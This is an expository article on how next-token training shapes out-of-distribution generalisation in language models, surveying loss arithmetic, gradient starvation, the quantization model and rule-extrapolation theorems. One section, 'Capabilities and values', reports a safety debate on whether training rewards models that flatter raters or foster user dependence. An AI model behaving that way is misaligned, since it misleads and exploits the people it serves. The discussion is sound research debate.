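# Out-of-distribution generalisation in language models and the role of next-token training

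## Next-token training and what counts as an unfamiliar input

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Companies that build chatbots start by training a network to do this on a huge body of existing writing. The trained model can handle many requests that nobody wrote out beforehand, but it tends to do worse the more a request differs from its training text. Researchers call performance on such unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution generalisation. Much of the debate about it is over whether a model whose training starts with next-token prediction learns general rules or mostly the surface patterns of text.

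### How next-token training works

Before training, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of one. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a text that opens "So long and thanks for", where a model might put 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and the rest on other tokens.

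Training then compares this distribution with the token that really came next. The penalty at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, and the next-token loss (also called cross-entropy loss) is the average penalty over a text of T predictions:

loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 2 | token 1) + log p(token 3 | tokens 1–2) + … ]

Take the sentence "The soup was too hot." and suppose a half-trained model, given the first word, assigns these (invented) probabilities to the tokens that follow:

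| Text so far | True next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | soup | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The soup | was | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The soup was | too | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The soup was too | hot | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The soup was too hot | . | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The penalties sum to 9.54, so the average loss is about 1.91. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would lower that average, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with more text.

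The loss at each token depends only on the probability the model gave the true token. At "hot", the loss is the same whether the model put the other 0.70 on "salty" and "cold" or on "Wednesday". Doubling the probability of the true token always lowers the loss by 0.69, whether that probability started at 0.02 or at 0.40.

During training, the model always predicts the next token from the original text so far, a method called teacher forcing. When it predicts the word after "The soup was too", it gets those four words even if it gave "cold" the highest probability after "The soup was". In use, there is no original text to follow, so the system picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and predicts again. If it picks "cold", it has to continue from "The soup was cold".

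Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that debates about these models repeatedly conflate the two procedures. Defenders cite the chain rule of probability, under which the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. A perfect next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any kind of text, including carefully planned text. Critics answer that real predictors are imperfect and that errors compound. With a 1% chance of error at each token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is over 86%. This calculation assumes that there is only one correct answer and that the model can't correct a mistake, which is too harsh for most writing. It also assumes that training produced a good predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the deeper risk is that it may not have, because teacher forcing gives the model part of the answer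 as input, which can let it fit the rest by a shortcut and never learn the step that mattered.

Free generation also creates unfamiliar inputs, because the model has to continue its own text. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) points out that a model trained only to continue text from its training data may behave inconsistently when it does this.

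### What makes an input out-of-distribution

A test is in-distribution when its examples come from the same source as the training data, with the same frequencies. Researchers usually make one by shuffling a dataset and holding some of it back. A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its examples differ from the training data in some stated way. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on the subject and classifies these differences by whether they change p(x), p(y|x) or both. Here p(x) is how often each input x appears, and p(y|x) is which output y is correct for that input. In next-token training, x is the text so far and y is the token that follows.

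Five kinds of shift come up again and again in work on language models:

- The inputs get longer. In one experiment that Hupkes and colleagues cite, researchers divided translation data so that the longer sentences landed in the test set.
- The parts are familiar but the combination is new. With an artificial language, a tester can remove every training example that uses two particular functions together, and leave plenty that use each of them separately.
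- The rule changes. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, so a model that learned on the first kind of review will get the second kind backwards.
- The inputs or outputs are rare. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple tales that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typos, and then tested on the same kind of story with typos planted in it. A rare output might be a surname that the training text mentions twice.
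- The domain is new. A translation system that learned from edited prose meets posts from an internet forum. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, large language models can get abruptly worse when the text switches to another language or to highly specialised jargon.

The mascara case differs from the other four because the same words call for one answer in training and another in the test. No learner can get such a test right without more information, and Hupkes and colleagues note that it is then unclear what good generalisation would be. Telling the model that the review is about mascara fixes this, because the input is now different and the rule can stay the same. So a failure under a changed rule counts against a model only if something in the prompt indicated the new rule.

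The term "OOD" is not very informative on its own. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the basic definition, a test distribution that differs from the training distribution, too broad to be useful. Any two sets of text differ in some way. A TinyStories story with a typo has new spelling but an ordinary plot, and a model could have trouble with the spelling while still following the plot. Similarly, a model's trouble with long inputs is weak evidence about how it will handle legal jargon. With chatbots, the shift can be in something other than the wording. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts the user's goals, the form of the interaction and the scoring rule as part of the distribution. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work which found that very long contexts and conversations of many turns were hard shifts for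 language models.

After naming a distribution shift, researchers also have to check that it is present. *Contextures* (2025) argues that pre-training sets are now so large that a test example is very unlikely to be missing from them, which leaves changes in frequency as the shift worth studying. That seems right for common questions and wrong for many others. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to pair two 20-digit numbers, and no body of text contains more than a tiny fraction of those sums. The text surely does contain addition, though, so the pair of numbers in a test problem can be new even when the operation is familiar.

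Outsiders cannot check whether test data is new to most well-known models. Hupkes and colleagues use the label "assumed shift" for studies that take the novelty of their test data for granted, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training data. Access has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, found that the average score had dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the things companies were most opaque about. Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download can still score poorly on disclosure. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all do so, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* puts them in the bottom half of companies. Even full disclosure would not settle what counts as "in-distribution". *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that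 the term is ambiguous because developers train models in several phases on different data.

When a model's training data is secret, a high score on a supposedly novel test is weak evidence that the model generalises, because test questions may have leaked into the data and pushed the score up. A low score is somewhat better evidence that it doesn't generalise.

### Inductive bias and where it comes from

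Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 with 16, because the numbers double. But the formula n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4, 8, and its next value is 14. Both rules fit the data, so a preference for one has to come from something other than the data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in 1980, and *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. This is now usually called inductive bias, and a learner needs it to make predictions about cases it has not seen.

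In a language model, the preference could come from at least four sources, and people who blame "next-token prediction" for a failure often mean several of them at once.

The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple path-finding task that two architectures failed to learn with teacher forcing. In some settings, training the model to predict several future tokens at once avoided the failure. This is decent evidence that the objective caused the failure, at least on that task.

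A network's architecture, or wiring, can affect how much data it needs. According to *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025), image-recognition networks that scan a picture with the same small filter everywhere can learn from fewer pictures than networks without that structure. The effect of architecture can be harder to isolate in language models. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) tested Transformers, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Both had more trouble learning a language when the preceding few symbols were less useful for predicting the next one. This preference for local clues is therefore probably not peculiar to either design. It could come from the objective, since both learned by predicting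 symbols, or from something the two designs have in common.

Training data also affects how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports Kawata and colleagues' finding that small Transformers trained on varied data learned to look up earlier material by its content, a method that kept working on new inputs. Those trained on uniform data learned a shortcut tied to position, which broke when the inputs changed. Such a comparison can vary the data while keeping the objective the same. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites another group's finding that data diversity and the choice of tokeniser mostly determine how well a language model performs. If that also holds for OOD tests, the objective is blamed too much for failures on them.

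The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Its settings include the step size, the number of examples per step and when to stop. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) lists all of these among the choices that affect which function training produces.

The starting weights also matter. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights*, networks with random starting weights performed quite differently depending on their architecture. Training the starting weights on many related tasks beforehand reduced these differences and sometimes eliminated them, but every architecture still failed badly on tasks far from that earlier training. In a chatbot, next-token training supplies the starting weights for all later training.

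### From pre-training to a deployed model

Next-token training on a large body of text is called pre-training, and the later stages are called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents all the stages for a family of models whose developers released the data, the intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and the final weights. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was pre-trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages of 100 billion tokens each followed, the first rich in mathematics, code and question answering, the second in long documents. The first of these also included instructions and written-out reasoning, so even the "base" model was trained on more than ordinary prose. These three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine. The developers later ran 21 more days of reinforcement learning on a smaller set of machines.

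Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as training "again by cross-entropy loss", so the objective is the same as in the soup example and only the text is different. Many developers, including Olmo's, then show the model pairs of responses and train it to favour the better one in each pair.

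Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the next-token objective. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the two formulas: fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of supplied responses, whereas RL maximises the expected reward, which is the average score of responses the model generates. The score can be as simple as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, when asked for 17 × 24, the model writes several attempts and a checker compares each final number with 408. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely, including steps that appear in no training text.

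McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, compares two chess programs. One has studied grandmaster games and outputs the move a grandmaster would probably play. The other has explored games of its own and outputs the move most likely to win. Both produce one move at a time, but only the first predicts what someone else would play, and a language model after RL is more like the second.

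The analogy is partly right, but it overstates the break. RL can only reinforce attempts the model already makes occasionally, and those depend heavily on pre-training and fine-tuning. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that modern post-training, with its massive fine-tuning, has largely gone back to fitting models to particular benchmarks and desired behaviours. In its experiments, models trained on fine-tuning data alone lagged behind fully pre-trained ones, but pre-training with less than 0.1% of the original compute closed up to 84% of the gap. This suggests that much of a deployed model's ability may come from next-token loss on curated answers, and comparatively little from next-token loss on the open web.

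So when a deployed model fails on an unfamiliar input, the cause may lie in the objective, the architecture, the data, the optimiser or any stage of training. That leaves three questions:

1. Why do language models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how much of the failure comes from next-token training?
2. Is next-token training an efficient route to generalisation? Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that models generalise far worse than people do, and people learn from far less text.
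3. Does the shared-feature account, on which training favours whatever helps to predict many different texts, explain which inputs models get right and which they get wrong?

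## Why the loss may favour features that many texts share

Next-token loss is an average, so a feature that helps a little at a great many positions can lower it more than one that helps a lot at very few. The shared-feature account builds on this. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Pre-training changes a network's weights so as to lower its average next-token loss.
2. A feature lowers that average by the share of positions where it helps, multiplied by how much it helps there. The product is the feature's loss saving.
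3. Gradient descent builds features with large loss savings sooner.
4. Capacity, data or training time runs out before the network has built every useful feature.

If all four hold, a trained model consists largely of features that many texts share, and its answer to an unfamiliar input depends on what those features do with that input.

A common feature can reduce average loss far more than a rare one that helps more wherever it applies, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats. Reducing it by 0.2 nats at a position means multiplying the probability of the true token by about 1.2, and reducing it by 2 nats means multiplying that probability by about 7.4. Suppose learning a local pattern, such as which kinds of word tend to follow "the", reduces loss by 0.2 nats at one position in five. This reduces average loss by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04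 nats per token. Suppose learning a rule for adding numbers reduces loss by 2 nats wherever the text gives the answer to a sum, which happens at one position in 100,000. This reduces average loss by only 2 × 0.00001 = 0.00002 nats per token, which is 2,000 times less.

### A pessimistic and an optimistic version

On the pessimistic view, the features that many texts share are mostly shallow, such as common phrases, formats and words that tend to occur together. The network learns these first, and they crowd out general circuits, the computations that apply the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The model is then fluent on ordinary text but unreliable on text unlike it.

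The optimistic version uses the same arithmetic to compare a general rule with memorised answers. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, point out that memorising answers to continue texts such as "2534 + 7261 =" becomes very inefficient once the numbers are large. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. If the sums in the invented example covered those pairs evenly, one memorised answer would help at about one position in eight trillion, which is less than once in the 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pre-training stage. The rule for addition helps with every pair, so it lowers the loss 81 million times as much as a single memorised answer. On this version, sharing favours general circuits because they lower the loss in every text where they apply.

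The loss favours the local pattern over the addition rule by a factor of 2,000, but it favours the addition rule over a memorised sum by a factor of 81 million. The account therefore predicts very little unless we specify what the general circuit competes with. Partly correct shortcuts complicate the comparison. If a rough guess at the size of the answer already reduces the loss by 1.5 of the 2 nats, learning the exact rule reduces it by only another 0.5.

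| | Pessimistic version | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Order of learning | Shallow patterns come first, general circuits late or never | Shallow patterns may come first, but general circuits follow once they cover enough cases |
| Rare tasks | The model does badly on whatever is rare in its training text | The model does well on a rare task if common tasks use the same circuit |
| Scale | Larger models mostly add rarer shallow patterns, so OOD scores lag behind | Larger models add circuits that serve many tasks, so OOD scores improve as the loss falls |
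| Capacity | A small network fills up with shallow patterns | A small network has no room for long lists of cases, so a rule is the cheaper solution |

Both versions allow a model to learn common patterns early, so seeing this happen is not evidence for either. Rare tasks are a better test if the tester can tell which of them share a circuit with common tasks.

### Shortcuts, simplicity and gradient starvation

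Most of these ideas come from earlier work on classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that works in the training data but has little to do with the task. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with Hans, a horse that became famous in 1904 for seeming to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, when he was reacting to unconscious signals from his trainer. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complicated ones. According to the paper, practitioners already knew that gradient descent tends to learn strongly correlated, fast-to-learn features first, but nobody fully understood under what conditions this happens.

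The term "gradient starvation" comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a classifier for two categories. Every example of one category contains feature A, and a fraction λ of them also contain feature B. Neither feature ever appears in the other category, so B is just as reliable as A and merely rarer. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on the category. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they proved a limit on how confident the network can then be about an example that contains only B:

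log-odds given B alone ≤ λ × log-odds given A alone

If feature B appears in a tenth of the examples and the network is 99.99% confident given feature A, its confidence given B alone is at most 72%. The network can already use A to classify the examples that contain both features. As the loss on those examples falls, their gradient shrinks, so the network learns little about B. More training raises the limit extremely slowly. Before the network could be 99% confident given B, its chance of error given A would have to fall to about one in 10²⁰.

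Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tried this on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened the dog pictures and darkened the cat pictures, then trained a standard network to tell the two apart. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way, but 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than chance. The animals' shapes were visible in every training picture, but brightness alone was enough to separate the cats from the dogs.

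*Gradient Starvation* defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's response to the second at the training optimum, the point where no small change to the weights would lower the loss further. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified two-feature case with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. It also reports an experiment in which a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two curved clusters of points. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the clusters, the network ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies did not help, but penalising large outputs instead of large weights did.

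A starved feature can therefore stay starved, but both papers also describe a benefit. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that gradient starvation may be part of why neural networks generalise well, since a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples. *Gradient Starvation* specifies that the effect can prevent overfitting when the training and test data share the same dominant feature. More generally, simplicity bias helps if the simple feature still works in the new setting, but the training loss contains no information about whether it will.

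### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues applied frequency-based reasoning to language models, with a different puzzle in mind. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly along a power law, yet particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. The quantization model explains this by supposing that knowledge and skills come in discrete pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not. A well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first. The share of positions where the k-th quantum helps follows a power law, for some positive number α:

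p(k) ∝ k^−(α+1)

In the simplest case, each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount, b − a, wherever it helps. A network that has learned the first n quanta is then missing the savings from all the others:

excess loss = (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ] ∝ n^−α (approximately)

Each term is a frequency times a benefit, as in the addition example. Capacity and data both limit n. If every quantum takes up C weights, a network with N weights has room for about N/C of them. If learning a quantum takes τ examples, a training set of D examples is enough to learn every quantum k for which D × p(k) is at least τ.

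Michaud and colleagues first checked the mechanism on artificial data. Each input was a string of ones and zeros, part of which identified one of 500 subtasks while the rest held the data. Each subtask had its own set of three bits, and the network had to work out whether they contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, and networks learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least common. The average loss across all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can produce a power law when the data has the right structure.

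The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, with an exponent of 0.083, so ten times as many weights cut it by only about 17%. To look for quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the model had to continue a numbered sequence. The predicted slope for the fall in group size with rank was −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is compatible with the theory but also with many others.

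Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, which they call quanta. For most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one, which fits their theory only if several quanta contribute to each prediction. They also suggest that quanta may depend on one another, although their theory treats them as independent.

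Later papers have kept the idea that skills are learned in order of usefulness but disputed the rest. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) makes a skill's usefulness proportional to the number of additional tokens it helps to predict, without assuming a power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) disputes the claim that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, arguing that this makes sense only for stochastic gradient descent, the simplest optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The objection seems right about the exact formula, but the rough ordering still holds, since the 500-subtask experiment used Adam.

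Dependence between skills matters more for the shared-feature account. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for leaving this largely unexplored. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), other researchers have since found that broad training can supply the prerequisites of a narrow skill, and that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. For example, if adding long numbers requires lining up digits by place value, and the network has already learned to do this from prices and tables, it has less left to learn than the rarity of sums would suggest. Dependence can also slow learning, because a circuit with one part missing may not reduce the loss at all, which gives gradient descent little signal for building it.

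### Order of learning and end point

The pessimistic version is weak where it infers that features learned first will crowd out others. A common feature produces a large gradient only while the model is still getting it wrong. For a single prediction, the upward push on the true token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so the push is fifty times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99.

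Much of language is never that predictable, but the gradient still shrinks as the model learns. Suppose "hot" follows "The soup was too" 30% of the time and the model has learned to give it a probability of 0.30. When "hot" comes next, training pushes its score up by 0.70, and when another word comes next, training pushes it down by 0.30. Since 0.3 × 0.70 equals 0.7 × 0.30, the pushes cancel on average. Any average push that remains comes from probabilities the model still gets wrong. Pythia's losses are consistent with this. Tokens with a loss near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats.

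If any feature takes 10,000 useful examples to learn, the local pattern from the invented example, which helps at one position in five, needs 50,000 tokens of text, while the addition rule needs a billion. The model would therefore learn the local pattern much earlier. But at that rate Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens would contain 55 million sums, 5,500 times as many as necessary, so the model would have both features by the end of training. Frequency therefore explains the order in which a model learns features better than it explains which features it finally has.

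Several papers from 2026 make narrower claims that are close to the pessimistic version. The most explicit is *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), which argues that, in fine-tuning on curated responses, fitting easy tokens such as common phrases exhausts the "optimization budget" before the model can learn the rare, robust features that generalisation requires. But the paper also describes the loss on easy tokens as falling to near zero, at which point they contribute almost no gradient. The argument therefore works for short training runs, which fine-tuning runs often are, but much less well for training on trillions of tokens.

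*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the shape of the loss. Near a minimum, the gradient in any direction is the curvature of the loss in that direction times the remaining distance to the minimum. The paper assumes that curvature is much larger in directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning, and reports evidence for this. If the distances are comparable, syntax dominates each update. But the syntactic distance shrinks as the network learns syntax. If the curvature differs by a factor of 100, the gradient for meaning becomes the larger one once the syntactic distance is less than a hundredth of the semantic distance. High curvature still slows learning in the flatter directions after that, because it limits how large a step training can take without becoming unstable. The paper's claim of "much slower progress" is about the speed of learning.

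A model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and training generally updates that list only when the token appears. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that, over 200 billion training tokens, the rarest tokens get about a millionth of the gradient signal that the most common ones get. This is good evidence that a model may learn little about a rare surname, but poor evidence about general circuits, because an embedding belongs to one token, whereas an addition circuit can learn from sums with any digits in them. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also shows, through its analysis of the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient, that the training signal for a feature can come from more than the next token.

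Frequency can still determine what a model has learned by the end of training. If a rule helps at only one position in ten billion, Olmo 3's pre-training text would contain about 550 examples of it, well short of 10,000. A model can also run out of capacity. In the quantization model, a network with room for a million quanta never learns the next one, however long it trains, but this assumes that every quantum takes up equal room. A rule that replaces 81 million stored sums saves a lot of space, so a shortage of capacity might favour general circuits, as the optimistic version predicts.

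The other circumstance is redundancy, where the pessimistic version is strongest. The network failed to learn the shapes of cats and dogs because brightness alone gave the right answer for every training picture. Common phrases don't give the answer to a four-digit sum, so the loss there stays high, and so does the gradient towards a rule. But if nearly all the sums in the training text used single digits, 100 memorised answers would cover them, and almost nothing would push the network towards general addition. It would then fail on longer numbers despite having seen millions of sums. The pressure to learn a general rule therefore depends on how much loss the shortcuts leave on the training text, which is hard to judge from frequency alone. Studies of training checkpoints could test whether shallow and general circuits displace one another in real models.

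### Capabilities and values

In August 2026, AI safety researchers debated whether the optimistic version applies to a model's values as well as its skills. According to the case against this, better general reasoning lowers almost any loss, so training teaches some of it even when the data contains errors or the task isn't quite what its designers intended. Good values don't have this advantage. If human raters tend to prefer agreeable responses, a model that flatters them scores better than a sincere one. A model that stopped to ask whether its work was worthwhile might get through fewer mathematics problems than one that never did.

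Another part of the argument is that a model can correct some learned errors more easily than others after training. Suppose a model has wrongly learned to expect logarithms to start with the digit 2. If it uses a wrong logarithm in a program, the results will be bad, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. If the model has instead learned to make people dependent on it, there is no failed program to alert it, and whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

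This is a plausible explanation of why skills and values might generalise differently, but it is an argument rather than experimental evidence. It also assumes, without much support, that networks learn whatever is useful almost everywhere. The addition rule is useful in every sum, but a network may still learn a shortcut instead if the shortcut achieves a low loss. The point about self-correction applies to models that act and see the results, and has little bearing on a model during pre-training, which only continues text that someone else wrote.

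The debate also included a related warning that many plans for making AI safe depend on unexplained OOD generalisation. Developers train a model on answers that people can check and hope that its good behaviour carries over to answers they can't. Plans to train one model to explain another's internal workings have the same problem, because the training can use only questions whose answers people can verify. The proposed remedy was to avoid such a step, show that it is smaller than in competing plans, or test it and understand it in depth.

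One reply was that forecasts of AI capabilities often rely on an equally unexplained step. Another was that researchers should measure generalisation but not rule it out in advance, since anyone who had done so would have expected neural networks not to work at all. Training on enough good examples did work for next-token prediction. A third reply was that language models probably already represent human values fairly well, because predicting what people write requires it. The shared-feature account would predict this, since a great many texts depend on what somebody wants or disapproves of. But a model lowers its loss by predicting those judgements, and it can predict them without acting on them.

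## What mathematical results say about generalising from next-token loss

Two features can lower the loss equally but affect the output differently on an unfamiliar input. Several theorems quantify how large that difference can be. Others show that a low enough loss guarantees more than accurate next-token prediction, as long as the text, or at least each step of the task, is familiar.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

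The expected next-token loss is the entropy of the text plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The entropy is the unpredictability that no model can remove. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero when they match. Both are averages over text that the source produces, so if the source never produces a certain opening, the model's predictions after that opening don't affect the loss.

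Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this non-identifiability: even unlimited data and the lowest possible loss don't determine what a model does with such prompts. Their example is a language made up of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. It has two rules. Every string contains as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, and nothing that follows can repair it. The counting rule can still hold if the model adds two b's. Here are two imaginary models with exactly the same loss:

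| Text so far | Occurs in training? | Model 1 continues with | Model 2 continues with |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Yes | a or b, with the true probabilities | a or b, with the true probabilities |
| aab | Yes | b | b |
| aabb | Yes | end of string | end of string |
| abaa | No | bb, then end of string | end of string |

Reizinger and colleagues trained small Transformers on every string of this kind up to 256 symbols long, then gave them eight-symbol prompts that begin no string in the language. On average, the models balanced the a's and b's in 43.7% of cases. Two other groups of models got extra training on such prompts, one with balanced completions and the other with unbalanced ones. According to *Position*, all three groups had nearly the same loss on ordinary strings (0.0215 for normal training, 0.0199 with balanced examples and 0.0223 with unbalanced ones), but the models given balanced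 examples followed the counting rule 83% of the time, while those given unbalanced examples never did.

So models with the same loss can behave either way. This doesn't mean that ordinary training would produce either extreme, because the second and third groups had seen examples of what to do. But even the 20 ordinary runs, which differed only in random seed, ranged from 34% to 63%.

Hardly any prompt is strictly impossible in real text, and if every prompt has some probability, only one set of predictions achieves the minimum loss. But training never quite reaches the minimum, and a model very close to it can still lack an important ability. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American". They start with an idealised text source for which a perfect predictor learns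 in context. They then alter the predictor only on texts that consist entirely of examples and a final question. On these texts, they give the two most likely answers the average of their probabilities, then make the runner-up very slightly more likely, so the altered predictor always ranks the wrong answer first. Its extra loss is at most about log 2 times the probability of such a text, and that probability shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. If each example halves the probability, 20 examples bring the extra loss below a millionth of a nat for the whole text.

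Nobody has shown that gradient descent would produce such a predictor, and real language models do learn in context. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that something other than the loss must be leading training to models with this ability.

### How badly a rare task can suffer

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, quantify how much extra error a model with near-minimal loss can make on rare tasks. They treat the training text as a mixture of sources and suppose that the model's total loss per sequence is within η bits of the minimum. They measure error by the squared gap between predicted and true probabilities, summed over a sequence. Averaged over the sources in their training proportions, the extra error is at most a constant times η. On a single source that supplies a share w of the training sequences, it can be as large as a constant times η/w.

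In the worst case, a model can become useless for a rare source while its average loss barely changes. Suppose every sequence from this source begins with the same opening, which occurs in one training sequence in a million. Replacing the model's next 1,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips between two symbols makes the model useless for the source, but adds at most one bit of loss per prediction. The average loss per sequence therefore rises by at most 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 bits.

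A third result covers shifts in frequency. If no source is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the error bound is of order log C + Cη. If the test consists entirely of a task that supplied a thousandth of the training text, C is 1,000. The theorem doesn't apply if the test includes a source that was absent from training, because then there is no finite C.

This is the same frequency-times-benefit arithmetic as in the shared-feature account, but it doesn't establish the pessimistic version, because η/w is only an upper bound. The theorem allows that a model could do much better on a rare task if it handles the task with a circuit it also needs for common ones.

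### Rule extrapolation across architectures

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) generalised the "abaa" test in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. A model learns a language in which every string obeys several rules, then gets a prompt that already breaks at least one of them. The model extrapolates if its completion still obeys a rule that the prompt left intact. This reverses the usual test of combining familiar parts, because the model has only seen the rules together and has to apply one without the other.

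They compared a simple linear model with a Transformer, an LSTM, xLSTM (an extended LSTM), and Mamba, a newer design that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. The linear model never learned the languages properly. For the others, the table gives the percentage of completions that obeyed the remaining rule, averaged over five runs. "Chance" is the score of a model that picks every symbol at random.

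| Language | Rule the prompt breaks | Rule that can still hold | Chance | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then a's and b's in any order | Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| b's, then a's | b's come first | Even number of a's | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| a's, then b's | a's come first | As many a's as b's | 15 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
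| Nested and [ ] | Round brackets match | Square brackets match | 13 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Alphabetical order | Equal numbers of all three | 0.3 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| and [ ] that may cross | Round brackets match | Square brackets match | 13 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

The Transformer did best on three of the six languages and nearly matched the LSTM on a fourth. It did worst on the two that depend on whether the number of a's is even, but it was also below chance there on familiar prompts, so those scores aren't really failures to extrapolate. Its test loss on the first language was 0.277, against 0.276 for the LSTM. A model can therefore fail to learn a rule that holds in every training string and still have almost the same loss as one that mostly follows it.

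Lower loss didn't mean better extrapolation either. On strings of a's followed by b's, the LSTM had the lower loss (0.019 against 0.022) but extrapolated the counting rule much less often. Both models had the same objective and data, so the difference must come from the architecture or from how well the training settings suited it.

But the ranking is fragile. Mészáros and colleagues reported the highest accuracy reached in each run and counted only completions that the model finished. The table's scores also come from always choosing the most likely next symbol. When the models sampled from their predictions instead, the LSTM seemed to do best. Fourteen people who saw three example strings and completed similar prompts balanced the a's and b's 42% of the time. That study is too small to support a ranking, but it suggests that the "right" completion isn't obvious to people.

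### An ideal learner that prefers simple explanations

If the data don't settle how to complete "abaa", is any answer more reasonable than another? Mészáros and colleagues propose a standard based on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction from the 1960s. Their learner considers every explanation of the data that a computer program can express. Each explanation i gives probabilities for the next token after any prompt, including prompts that it would never produce itself. The learner weights the explanations and averages their predictions:

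weight of i ∝ 2^(−Kᵢ) × (probability that i gives to the training data)

prediction = sum over all i of (weight of i) × (probability that i gives to the next token after this prompt)

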